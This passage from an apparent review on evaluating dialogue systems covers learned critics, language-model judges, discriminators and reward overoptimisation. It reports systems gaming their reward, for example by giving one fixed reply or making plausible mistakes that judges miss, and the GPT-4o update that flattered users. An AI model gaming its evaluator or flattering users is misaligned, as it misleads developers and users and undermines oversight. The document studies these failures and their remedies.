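The same critic, AutoJudge, failed when Deriu and Cieliebak used its scores to train a dialogue system by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the system writes a reply, the evaluator scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring replies more probable. After thousands of steps, the system may write replies it would almost never have produced before. The total reward from AutoJudge rose from 21.7 to 37.4 over 80 episodes, but the conversations often became incoherent or completely useless.

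Deriu and Cieliebak suspect that AutoJudge was trained on too few kinds of bad reply. Its training data came from finished systems, which seldom leave a reply empty or give everyone the same answer, so it could not learn that these are bad. Adding artificial bad examples to the training data lowered AutoJudge's correlation with raters from 0.57 to 0.50 and did not improve the reinforcement learning.

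Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, found similar gaps in ADEM, the critic on which AutoJudge was modelled. They took Twitter conversations whose real replies people had rated at least 4 out of 5 on average, and changed or replaced those replies.

| Reply | ADEM's average score |
|---|---|
| Real reply | 2.75 |
| Real reply with its words in reverse order | 2.75 |
| Real reply with its words jumbled | 2.73 |
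| Reply from a barely trained system | 2.64 |
| The earlier conversation repeated back | 3.03 |
| One fixed, irrelevant sentence | 3.18 |

The scores of the real replies had a standard deviation of only 0.34, so these gaps are large for ADEM scores. The fixed sentence scored above the real reply in 87% of conversations. A system trained on ADEM's scores could therefore score well by learning that one sentence.

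Sai and colleagues also searched 470,000 tweets for the ones that ADEM would score highest as replies, and the top scores averaged 3.93. People rated a sample of these top-scoring replies 1.9 on average, so ADEM scored them above real replies that people had rated at least twice as highly. This is also best-of-n selection, but the tweets were written to other people about other things, so few of them suit the conversation, and ADEM can't identify the ones that do.

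Deriu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to search for weaknesses in dialogue evaluators. They trained BlenderBot to score highly on six evaluators that need no reference reply, including MAUDE and three versions of USR, using each of three sets of conversations. They ran each experiment ten times and examined the highest-scoring run. In 13 of the 18 experiments, the system gave the same reply to everything. In three it copied parts of the conversation, sometimes changing "you" to "I", and in two it filled a fixed template with words from the conversation.

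In 15 of the 18 cases, these replies had higher average scores than human ones. The fixed reply that scored well on MAUDE for everyday conversations wished the user luck and asked about a new car, whatever the subject. It scored 0.985 out of 1, compared with 0.898 for human replies. The two templates, which came from training against the full version of USR, scored below human replies.

Replies copied from the conversation scored higher than human replies on the full version of USR in all three sets, so there was an easier way to score well that training had not found. The random replies used as bad examples for USR were mostly off topic, whereas a copied reply is always on topic.

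USR's scores also agreed with people's ratings better than the other critics' scores did. On the same three sets of conversations, the full version's correlations with crowdworkers' ratings were between 0.56 and 0.59. The rated replies came from ordinary systems and people, and none of them just repeated the conversation. A high correlation on such replies is little evidence of how a critic will score the replies that a system learns to write for it.

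### Can a better evaluator resist?

In *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025) tested agreement and resistance separately. They wrote rules that turn any human reply into about 20 worse ones. Some are ungrammatical, some repeat the conversation, some have a speaker's label attached, and some have no content. The researchers then counted how often an evaluator failed to score the human reply above the altered one. They tested judges built on four language models, along with UniEval, a smaller model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about replies.

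The next table gives the results for everyday conversations. The judges gave either whole numbers from 1 to 5 or probability-weighted averages.

| Evaluator | Rank correlation with raters | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, weighted | 0.53 | 3% |
| GPT-4, whole numbers | 0.56 | 10% |
| GPT-3.5, whole numbers | 0.51 | 17% |
| Mixtral, whole numbers | 0.51 | 23% |
| Llama 2, whole numbers | 0.42 | 23% |
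| UniEval | 0.35 | 23% |

The last three evaluators failed equally often, although their correlations with raters ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. Weighting slightly reduced GPT-4's agreement with people but made it fail much less often, because whole-number scores frequently tie. Some failures are minor, however, because some altered replies differ from the human one only in punctuation. When Sai and colleagues had people rate replies without punctuation, the average was 4.83 out of 5.

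More worryingly, language model judges have given high scores to replies with no content. On one set of conversations, Llama 2 failed to put the human reply above such replies 14% of the time. GPT-4 failed between 1% and 3% of the time. The GPT-4 model dates from May 2024, and newer judges may do better still. But the altered replies came from a fixed list, and nobody had trained a system to find the judges' weaknesses, so a low failure rate doesn't rule out tricks that aren't on the list.

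### How quality rises and then falls

Tuning a system further to please a critic can make its replies worse, which would not happen if the critic's scores were just true quality plus noise. Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022. Using human raters would have required a huge number of ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller critics on 90,000 of them. They then tuned GPT-3 systems to score well with the smaller critics and tracked the large model's scores.

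They measured the amount of tuning with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for an unchanged system and grows as its replies become less like those it would originally have given. For best-of-n sampling, it is

$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality closely followed these two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

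RL stands for reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the critic and differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ is how strongly the critic's errors then reduce it.

With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ in the best-of-n curve, choosing from ten replies raises quality by 0.90. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 replies and falls to 1.16 at 60,000. The critic's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would not notice that quality had started to fall. This is overoptimisation, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

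Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using pools of up to 1,000 replies, and it then predicted the results for pools of up to 60,000. Larger critics and more training data both made the decline milder. Critics trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than guessing. Increasing the size of the tuned system did not worsen the problem, but the researchers warned that their curves might fail for future systems able to manipulate a critic on purpose.

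They attribute the decline mainly to distribution shift, because tuning leads a system to write replies unlike any in the critic's training data. Selecting on noise makes the gain smaller than the score indicates, but can't cause a decline by itself.

Developers can also skip the separate critic and train a system directly on people's choices between replies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality, as judged by GPT-4, also rose and then fell with this method. Correcting for length did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline can begin before the system has gone through its training data once.

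### Training against a judge

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) compared a judge's scores with people's choices in ordinary conversation. They trained a small Qwen model to predict what a person would say next in written conversations about everyday life. The judge, which started as the same model, scored each prediction on how similar its meaning was to what the person had actually said and how much of the same information it included, for a total between 0 and 2.

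The judge's scores rose steadily during training, to about 1.4 for a system that replied at once and about 1.8 for one that first wrote out its reasoning. Two people then compared 100 replies from each system with the real ones, without knowing which was which. The system had a win rate of 36.5% before training, but neither version won any comparisons after training on the judge's scores. Their replies had become long and over-accommodating, full of needless affirmations.

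The researchers also measured the log-probability that each system gave to the real replies, where a figure closer to zero means a better prediction.

| System | Log-probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Trained on the judge's scores | −4.4 | 0% |
| Same, with written reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Trained to predict real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
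| Same, with written reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

Reasoning made the system better at whichever goal it was tuned for. When it was tuned to please the judge, reasoning made its replies even less like a person's.

This judge was given the real reply, so a reference does not always prevent such failures. But it was a weak judge, and the evidence that it agreed with people was indirect. Claude Opus 4.5's scores for meaning and information correlated above 0.5 with human ratings, and the small judge's scores correlated above 0.5 with Claude's. If both correlations were exactly 0.5 and the two models' errors were unrelated, the small judge's correlation with people would be only 0.25.

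Gandhi and colleagues blocked some of the simpler tricks with filters and added a length term to the reward, but the system found others. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use for training.

A second judge used to check the first may miss the same errors. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained systems against judges that had no reference answer. The systems learned to make plausible mistakes that judges from other model families also failed to catch.

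### When the users are the evaluator

All these experiments placed an intermediary between the system and the people it was meant to please. OpenAI had a similar failure in 2025 with feedback that came directly from users. On April 25 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

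OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An update to GPT-4o added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A user may give a thumbs-up to praise for a plan long before learning whether the plan was good.

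OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update were generally positive, and so were its trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trials could not have been much of a safeguard, because they relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as the new reward. If users press thumbs-up for flattery, a model that flatters them will do well on both the trials and the reward. More data or a more accurate critic would not have helped either, because the problem was what the feedback measured. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged this gap in their own experiment. They used a model's score as "true quality", so they could not test what happens when raters approve of something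 that only seems good.

OpenAI's account gives no measurements and doesn't separate the effect of the new reward from the effects of the update's other changes, such as changes to the model's memory of past conversations. The account is therefore good evidence of what the company's tests missed, but weaker evidence that the new reward caused the problem. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good.

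### How well the remedies work

The most direct remedy is to keep collecting ratings of the system's latest replies and retraining the critic on them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, they collected comparisons of the latest system's replies to 1,000 instructions, retrained the critic and retuned the system. The comparisons again came from a larger reward model instead of people.

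Overoptimisation fell and true quality rose over successive rounds, but with most methods the improvement flattened after three. A little overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method. Training each new critic on the comparisons from all the rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the tuning from the original system each round was reliable, while systems that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early damage.

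Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns from their curve for reinforcement learning. If the constants stay the same and developers split the tuning equally into $k$ rounds, the extra gain is

$$\beta\, d \ln k$$

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so fresh ratings are good value at first. At the earlier price of $0.30 per comparison of two finished conversations, 1,000 comparisons would cost a university about $300 per round, though a large assistant would need many more. The ratings also have to measure the right thing, since another million thumbs-up would not have fixed the problem with GPT-4o.

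An ensemble uses several critics in the hope that if one overrates a reply, the others won't. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested three ways of combining their scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and lowering the average when the scores differ. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 replies, the last two methods showed no overoptimisation. Plain averaging led to overoptimisation when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, probably because one critic's very high score can still raise the average.

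Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but removed it completely only when combined with a small KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the system moves away from its original behaviour. These results are encouraging, but the critics were small and the true scores again came from a reward model. An ensemble also can't detect an error that all its critics share, such as a bias towards flattery, which they might all learn from raters who like it.

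Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty on its own did much less. At a given distance from the original system, true quality was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had only the same effect as stopping early. They add that this result may depend on the exact settings. Stopping early is still useful if the developer knows when to stop.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the stopping point should depend on how many comparisons the critic learned from. In their model, true quality varies between replies with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and each rated reply has a probability $p$ of being a possible answer to a new message. With $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, the gain in quality can't exceed

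$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The smaller of the two terms sets the upper limit. If $K$ is smaller, the developer stops too soon to make full use of the ratings, but if it is larger, the system moves further than the ratings can guide it. For best-of-n sampling, the theory implies that a developer with ten times as many comparisons can usefully choose from three to ten times as many replies.

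To test the theory, the researchers trained critics on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For each critic, they found the pool size that gave the best true quality. This quality rose almost linearly with the square root of $\ln M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. When the labels had no added noise, that relationship accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation between critics. For the smallest critics, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. In either case, the returns on extra comparisons fall quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of $\ln M$ by only 40%, while the cost, at $0.30 each, rises from $180 to $90,000.

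Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested their rule with human preferences or by training a system. The rule also leaves $p$ and several constants unknown, so a developer can use it to adjust a limit that already works, but not to find one in the first place. Finding one requires an independent measure of quality. Aouad and colleagues could look up the 70-billion-parameter model's score for every pool size, but a developer who wants to please people has to stop at several points in the tuning and ask them.

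## Can a discriminator replace a human rater?

Researchers train a discriminator on recorded conversations in which they have replaced half of the replies with the system's replies to the same messages. They know where each reply came from, so they don't need human ratings.

For each message $o$ and reply $r$, the label $y$ is 1 if a person wrote the reply and 0 if the system did. Kannan and Vinyals trained their discriminator to maximise

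$$\sum_{(o,\,r,\,y)} \ln P(y \mid o, r)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 adds −0.11 to the sum and a probability of 0.1 adds −2.30, so confident mistakes cost the most. Researchers then measure the discriminator's accuracy on new conversations, again with half of the replies from people. The closer the accuracy is to 50%, the more humanlike they take the system to be.

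### What the accuracy measures

Suppose that an email asks "Are you going to Matt's party on Sunday?" and that people and a system answer with these invented frequencies.

| Reply | People | System | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 60% | System |
| No | 30% | 35% | System |
| Ya | 20% | 0% | Person |
| Maybe | 10% | 5% | Person |

A discriminator's best strategy is to label each reply with the source that gives it more often. This correctly labels 95% of the system's replies and 30% of people's, for an average accuracy of 62.5%.

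In general, let $h(r)$ be the probability that a person gives reply $r$, and $m(r)$ the probability that the system does. With equal numbers of each, the best accuracy is half the sum of the larger of the two probabilities over all replies. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them, and the probabilities in each column add up to 1, so

$$\text{best accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_r \max\{h(r), m(r)\} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\text{TV}, \qquad \text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_r |h(r) - m(r)|$$

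TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the system gives each reply as often as people do and 1 if they have no replies in common. In the table it is 0.25, so a quarter of the system's replies would have to change for its frequencies to match people's.

No discriminator can beat this limit except by luck in the test sample. An accuracy of 62.5% therefore implies a distance of at least 0.25. The distance may be much larger, since a better discriminator might find differences that this one missed. An accuracy of 50% proves nothing by itself, because a useless discriminator would get the same result.

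The distance also doesn't show whether a system is better or worse than people, so a system can be far from people because its replies are better than theirs. If people give 100 equally common replies to a message and a system always gives the best one, the distance is 0.99. The best discriminator would be right 99.5% of the time, so the system would score very badly by this measure.

### The Smart Reply experiment

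Kannan and Vinyals tested the idea on a network trained in the same way as the one behind Google's Smart Reply. They left this generator unchanged and trained a second recurrent network, the discriminator, to tell its replies from human ones, using emails that the generator had not seen. The discriminator was right 62.5% of the time. They found even this somewhat surprising, because the discriminator was no more powerful than the generator.

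To learn what the discriminator based its scores on, the researchers had the generator write 100 replies to each of 100 donated emails, then ranked the replies by the discriminator's score and by the generator's own probability. The discriminator's scores depended strongly on length, and long replies scored well even when they were incoherent. Among replies of equal length, the two rankings had an average correlation of −0.02. In one example, the question about Matt's party, the discriminator's top one-word replies were "Ya", "Maybe" and "Yeah", while the generator's were "Yes", "No" and "yes".

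People had already noticed that such generators write replies that are too short and overuse stock phrases such as "Thank you". The discriminator found both faults without ratings or anyone reading an email, which is a real success. But these faults are patterns across the system's replies, and the score of a single reply is much less informative. The ideal score for a reply is $h/(h+m)$, the chance that it came from a person. In the invented table, "Yes" scores 0.4, while "Ya" scores 1 because the system never says it, although it is no better an answer.

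Kannan and Vinyals had no human ratings with which to compare the scores.

### People given the same task

In *Adversarial Evaluation for Open-Domain Dialogue Generation*, Bruni and Fernández (2017) gave people the same task as their discriminator. They had trained the discriminator on 3.3 million passages from film scripts, subtitles and telephone calls, each ending with either its real last line or a random one from elsewhere. Like RUBER's network, it was therefore trained without any machine-written replies.

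On 900 passages of this kind, crowdworkers were right 64% to 68% of the time, depending on the source, and the discriminator was right 58% to 74% of the time. The crowdworkers' chance-corrected agreement was only about 0.30. They tended to accept random lines as plausible, and Bruni and Fernández suggest that people reject a reply only when it is utterly surprising.

The researchers then built a simple chatbot and mixed 30 of its replies from each source with as many real ones.

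| Source of the conversation | Discriminator's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 56.7% | 51.7% |
| Film scripts | 63.3% | 46.7% |
| Subtitles | 70.0% | 51.1% |

The figure for telephone calls could easily be due to chance. Over all 180 passages, though, the discriminator was right 63% of the time, which is very unlikely to be chance. People were right almost exactly half the time, and mistook the chatbot's replies for real ones in 66% to 80% of cases.

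The discriminator was better than people at detecting which replies were real, but it was a poor replacement for them because its judgements were almost unrelated to theirs (chance-corrected agreement ranged from −0.13 to 0.13). It tended to classify a reply as real when its internal vectors for the reply and the preceding lines were similar. Readers can't see that similarity, and a difference they can't detect may not matter to them.

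The test was hard for people because they saw only one or two lines of context, and the researchers had removed repeated replies, which would have given the chatbot away. Someone who talked to the chatbot for ten minutes would probably have noticed the repetition.

### Checking the discriminator

When a discriminator can't tell a system's dialogue from a human's, the system may be good or the discriminator may be bad. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to tell which, by training and testing the discriminator on pairs of sources for which the right result is known in advance.

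| Dialogues labelled "human" | Dialogues labelled "machine" | Accuracy of a perfect discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Also human | 50% |
| Machine-written | Also machine-written | 50% |
| Human | Random utterances | 100% |
| Human | Human, but with each reply replaced by the line that came after it | 100% |

The evaluator reliability error is the average gap between a discriminator's accuracy on a set of tests and the accuracy it should have on each. If the correct accuracies are 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%, a discriminator that scores 50%, 50%, 90% and 70% has an error of 0.10. Li and colleagues' simplest classifier, which used only which words occurred, had an error of 0.232, compared with 0.193 for the neural network they chose for their experiments and 0.152 for the best combination of features.

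They then measured how often each system fooled the network, calculated as one minus the network's accuracy. All the systems were trained on film subtitles, but they used different methods to select words. Greedy search takes the most probable next word every time. Beam search keeps several probable partial replies and picks the most probable complete one. Sampling draws each word at random according to its probability.

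| System | Fooling rate | Accuracy at telling its replies from random human ones |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 3.7% | 94.2% |
| Greedy search | 4.9% | 94.5% |
| Sampling | 37.2% | 67.9% |
| Trained against a discriminator | 9.8% | 95.2% |

Sampling has by far the highest fooling rate, but its replies were sometimes irrelevant or ungrammatical, and one read "objects pick objects up objects objects objects objects". Li and colleagues therefore added the check in the last column, which shows that sampled replies were also hard to tell from human lines taken at random from other conversations. A system can fool a discriminator just by being erratic, so a high fooling rate is a good sign only if the figure in the last column is also high.

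The system in the bottom row was trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward was a discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the reply. Li and colleagues updated the discriminator five times for every update of the system. The best version of the system received a separate reward for each word. If the system answers a question about someone's name with "I don't know", for example, "I" is a good start and only the rest deserves a penalty.

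For 200 messages, crowdworkers compared this system's replies with those of an older system that the researchers had designed to avoid dull answers. They preferred the new system 62% of the time and the old one 18%. In short conversations the figures were 72% and 10%. This is the best early evidence that training a system to fool a discriminator can produce replies that people prefer.

Li and colleagues' results are weaker evidence that the fooling rate can replace human ratings. Two versions of the older system had fooling rates of 7.3% and 9.0%, close to the 9.8% of the system trained with the discriminator, but people saw a large difference between the old and new systems. The discriminator also may not explain all of the improvement. Training on its reward alone was unstable, so Li and colleagues kept training the system on real replies as well.

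### Training against attackers

A discriminator trained on only one system's replies may fail on another's. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent this in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models* by training their discriminator, ATT, against a series of attackers. They used the loss used to train reward models, always treating the human reply as the preferred one.

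In each round, a dialogue system acts as the attacker, learning by reinforcement to raise its score until ATT's accuracy falls below a threshold or the system reaches a training limit. ATT then trains on the replies of this attacker and all earlier ones until it can recognise them all. Early attackers learn to write gibberish. One answered "Why does anything exist?" with mock-biblical nonsense. A system that continued from one of these attackers would find it hard to recover, so each new attacker starts from the original dialogue system.

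The researchers also found that attackers settled on one reply that worked for nearly every message. To make this harder, they multiplied the discriminator's score by that of a second classifier, which recognises replies taken at random from other conversations, and took the square root. A reply that ignores the message then scores badly. After about 30 rounds, ATT's accuracy against all the attackers so far stayed above 75%.

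The next table compares it with an ordinary discriminator trained on replies from DialoGPT, a dialogue system that learned from Reddit.

| Replies to detect | Ordinary discriminator | ATT |
|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, greedy search | 80.7% | 87.7% |
| DialoGPT, sampling | 45.8% | 69.5% |
| GPT-3, greedy search | 69.9% | 85.7% |
| GPT-3, sampling | 46.0% | 62.6% |

The lower two rows are the most informative because neither discriminator had trained on GPT-3, and ATT did much better on both. The ordinary discriminator did slightly worse than guessing on sampled replies, even those from DialoGPT. But in Deriu and colleagues' experiments, BlenderBot learned to get high scores from several evaluators, including ATT, with worthless replies, so 30 rounds of attack did not make ATT safe to tune against. The researchers measured only how well ATT detects machines and did not compare its scores with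 human ratings.

### Humanlike replies and good replies

Even a perfect discriminator would measure only how closely replies resemble human ones, which can mislead a developer choosing between sampling and search. Li and colleagues' network identified replies from greedy search as machine-written 95% of the time and sampled replies 63% of the time. For ATT on GPT-3, the gap was 23 points. A developer who trusted either discriminator would always choose sampling, yet Kannan and Vinyals reported that people usually found some search necessary for the best replies.

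The conflict arises because the total variation distance compares whole distributions of replies. People answer the same message in many ways, some of them odd, and sampling reproduces that variety. Search gives the safest reply every time, which no group of people would do. A user who sees a single reply can't tell how varied the others would have been and cares only whether this one is good. Search can still produce weak replies, such as GPT-3's greedy answer of "I don't know" to "Why does anything exist?"

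People can also act as discriminators, as in the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had 284 students and paid participants take turns as interrogators and witnesses. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person.

| System | Share of games in which the interrogator took it for the person |
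|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without one | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

All the language models were told to convince the interrogator that they were human. Models given the persona were also told to act as a 19-year-old who liked internet culture and didn't know much about the world. They were to leave out apostrophes and the full stops at the ends of sentences, and to keep most replies under five words.

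These instructions doubled GPT-4.5's success without making it more capable. They would also make it a worse assistant for almost any purpose. Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by style, such as a typing mistake, and seldom tested knowledge or reasoning. Those who judged a witness human for not knowing something were among the most often right. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, which some interrogators took for a person because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen call the Turing test a test of humanlikeness and not a direct test of intelligence.

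Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of its games. If it had been indistinguishable from a person, they would have done so in half. The conversations therefore differed, but the interrogators usually misjudged which side was human. A human discriminator can thus reward a stereotype of people, whereas a trained one at least learns from real examples.

### Do users want humanlike replies?

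If users always preferred the more humanlike reply, a discriminator could still serve as a rough substitute for ratings. In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) measured humanlike tone in more than 400,000 examples from five collections of human preferences. They used GPT-2, an older language model, to calculate how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" compared with "It said". "Hello!" scores high and computer code scores low.

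In all five collections, the replies people preferred had a less humanlike tone on average. The difference was small, at most about 4% in any collection, and it went the other way for greetings. People may have been choosing the better answer rather than responding to tone, because in several of the pairs that Cheng and colleagues print, the humanlike reply came from a much weaker model (Falcon against GPT-4, for example).

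Cheng and colleagues also ran a fairer test. They trained a Llama model to sound less humanlike and had people compare its replies with the original model's on 500 messages. People preferred the less humanlike version 40% of the time and the original 36%, a difference that could be chance. Some participants liked the original's friendliness, while others disliked an AI that pretended to be sorry. Participants' comments in *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) were similarly divided. One found humanlike text "more friendly and relatable", while another called it "creepy and less helpful".

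In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) paired 134 AI-written answers with real ones from the question-and-answer sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. A hundred people judged which answer seemed more human and which they would be more inclined to like or endorse. The AI's answer seemed more human in only 6.7% of pairs, but people preferred it in 60.4%. A discriminator that agreed perfectly with these people about humanness would therefore have given the AI's answers low scores, even though people preferred them more often.

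The study used written posts rather than conversations, and asking both questions together may have influenced the answers. The results also don't show that sounding human is a disadvantage. When Zhang and colleagues edited the AI's answers to remove laboured explanations, the share that seemed more human rose to 31.1%, and the share that people preferred rose slightly, to 67.4%. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) also found that people don't always prefer human texts, and it suggests treating "human-like" and "liked by humans" as separate goals.

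### Where resemblance is the goal

Discriminators are more useful when researchers want a model to imitate people. For example, many developers now test assistants on simulated users, which are language models that play the person asking for help. A good simulated user makes the same vague requests and loses patience at the same points as a real one, so it makes sense to judge simulated users by whether a discriminator can tell them from real ones.

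In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator, UserLM-2.0, with several rewards. Some rewarded it for conveying everything the user was supposed to want and for ending the conversation at the right time. Another rewarded it for fooling a discriminator that judged whether the user's messages came from a real conversation. With a fixed discriminator, the simulator learned within 75 training steps to get the maximum reward by writing fewer, longer messages. The researchers therefore retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on half recent and half older conversations, much as ATT kept its earlier attackers.

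The researchers compared this method with four alternatives. In the next table, a conversation passes if at least one of three detectors scores it 0.5 or higher. The last column shows the average score from one of the three, Pangram, an AI-text detector that the researchers did not train.

| Reward for sounding natural | Conversations that passed | Pangram's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained discriminator | 71.8% | 59.2% |
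| No such reward | 42.0% | 34.4% |
| Judge that compares with a real conversation | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Judge that scores from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 13.1% |
| Fixed discriminator | 11.3% | 10.1% |

Using a poor reward for naturalness gave worse results than using none. The judges probably failed because nobody can describe in a prompt everything that makes users' messages look real, while a discriminator can learn it from examples. The same problem may affect *SimulatorArena* (2025), which uses GPT-4o as the judge in a Turing test of simulated users.

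The retrained discriminator mostly preserved what the simulator could already do, since 68.2% of the simulator's conversations had passed before this training began. By the strictest measure, the simulator got worse. A new discriminator specialised in this simulator gave its conversations an average probability of 9.4% of being real, down from 25.3%. The test requires fooling only one detector in three, so passing it falls far short of matching real users.

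Discriminators of simulated users also rely on irrelevant clues, as the Smart Reply discriminator did with length. Gul and colleagues had to hide the assistant's messages from their discriminator because the assistant's style differed between the simulated and real conversations, and that difference alone was enough to tell them apart perfectly. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), a classifier that used 19 measures of behaviour separated real users from simulated ones mainly by message style and pacing, such as how often they wrote very short messages. These differences are real faults in a simulated user, unlike the difference in the assistant's style.

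The best evidence that a discriminator can improve an evaluation comes from Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*. They simulated users of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them worked. After each simulated message, a discriminator estimated the probability $p$ that the session was real. The message's reward was the change in the log-odds:

$$r_t = \ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \ln\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}$$

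If a message lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.2, its reward is −1.39. The researchers found the messages with the lowest rewards, had the simulator write eight alternatives to each, and trained it to prefer the best one. They then trained a new discriminator and repeated the process.

To test whether the greater realism was useful, the researchers ran 14 versions of the chatbot with simulated users and measured how often each made a mistake. Before the discriminator training, these rates had a correlation of 0.53 with the rates in real conversations. The correlation was 0.82 after two rounds of training and 0.78 after three. With GPT-4o as an untrained simulated user, it was 0.48. Untrained simulators are too agreeable, so the chatbot seems to make fewer mistakes with them than it does with real people. The evidence is limited because GPT-5 counted the mistakes and, with only 14 chatbots,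 the true value behind the 0.82 could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.94. But the test checks the result against something other than the discriminator's own judgements, which Kannan and Vinyals did not do.

A discriminator can still detect an imitation that is good enough to fool people. After two rounds, members of Zhu and colleagues' team picked the real session from a pair 56% of the time across 100 pairs, which is close to what guessing would give. The discriminator was right 54% of the time after the user's first message, 67% after the fifth and 76% after the tenth, as small differences added up. In *TRACER* (2026), people identified the real user 49.5% of the time against a specially trained simulator and over 98% of the time against general language models. People couldn't tell the trained simulator from the real user, but there may still have been differences they missed.

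Developers can also train a model to imitate something better than ordinary human replies. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the discriminator learns to tell a small model's replies from those of a stronger teacher model, and the small model trains to fool it. According to the description in *SODA* (2026), the discriminator's warm-up stage uses the Bradley–Terry loss, as a reward model would, with the teacher's reply as the winner. The discriminator then keeps learning as the small model improves.

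Training a discriminator to compare replies with a teacher model's instead of people's avoids the objection that people write many dull or unhelpful replies, but the teacher's mistakes become part of the standard. Ye and colleagues report that a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on one set of chat messages. GPT-4o scored the replies, so the claim that they were good, and not just similar to the teacher's, depends on that model's judgement.

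## Can research groups pool their discriminators?

A discriminator trained on one system may overlook the faults of another, but several discriminators together might overlook fewer. Kannan and Vinyals proposed that each group share its discriminator, but they didn't try this or say how to combine the results.

### A pool of three

Suppose groups A, B and C each have a dialogue system and a discriminator trained to recognise that system's replies. The table below gives invented fooling rates on an equal mix of human and system replies, so 50% means the discriminator did no better than guessing. It leaves out each discriminator's result on its own group's system, because a group could raise its own score by supplying a bad discriminator.

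| System | A's discriminator | B's discriminator | C's discriminator | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 48% | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| B | 40% | – | 47% | 43.5% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 38% | – | 44% | 38% |

System A comes first by either rule. C beats B on the average but loses to it on the worst case.

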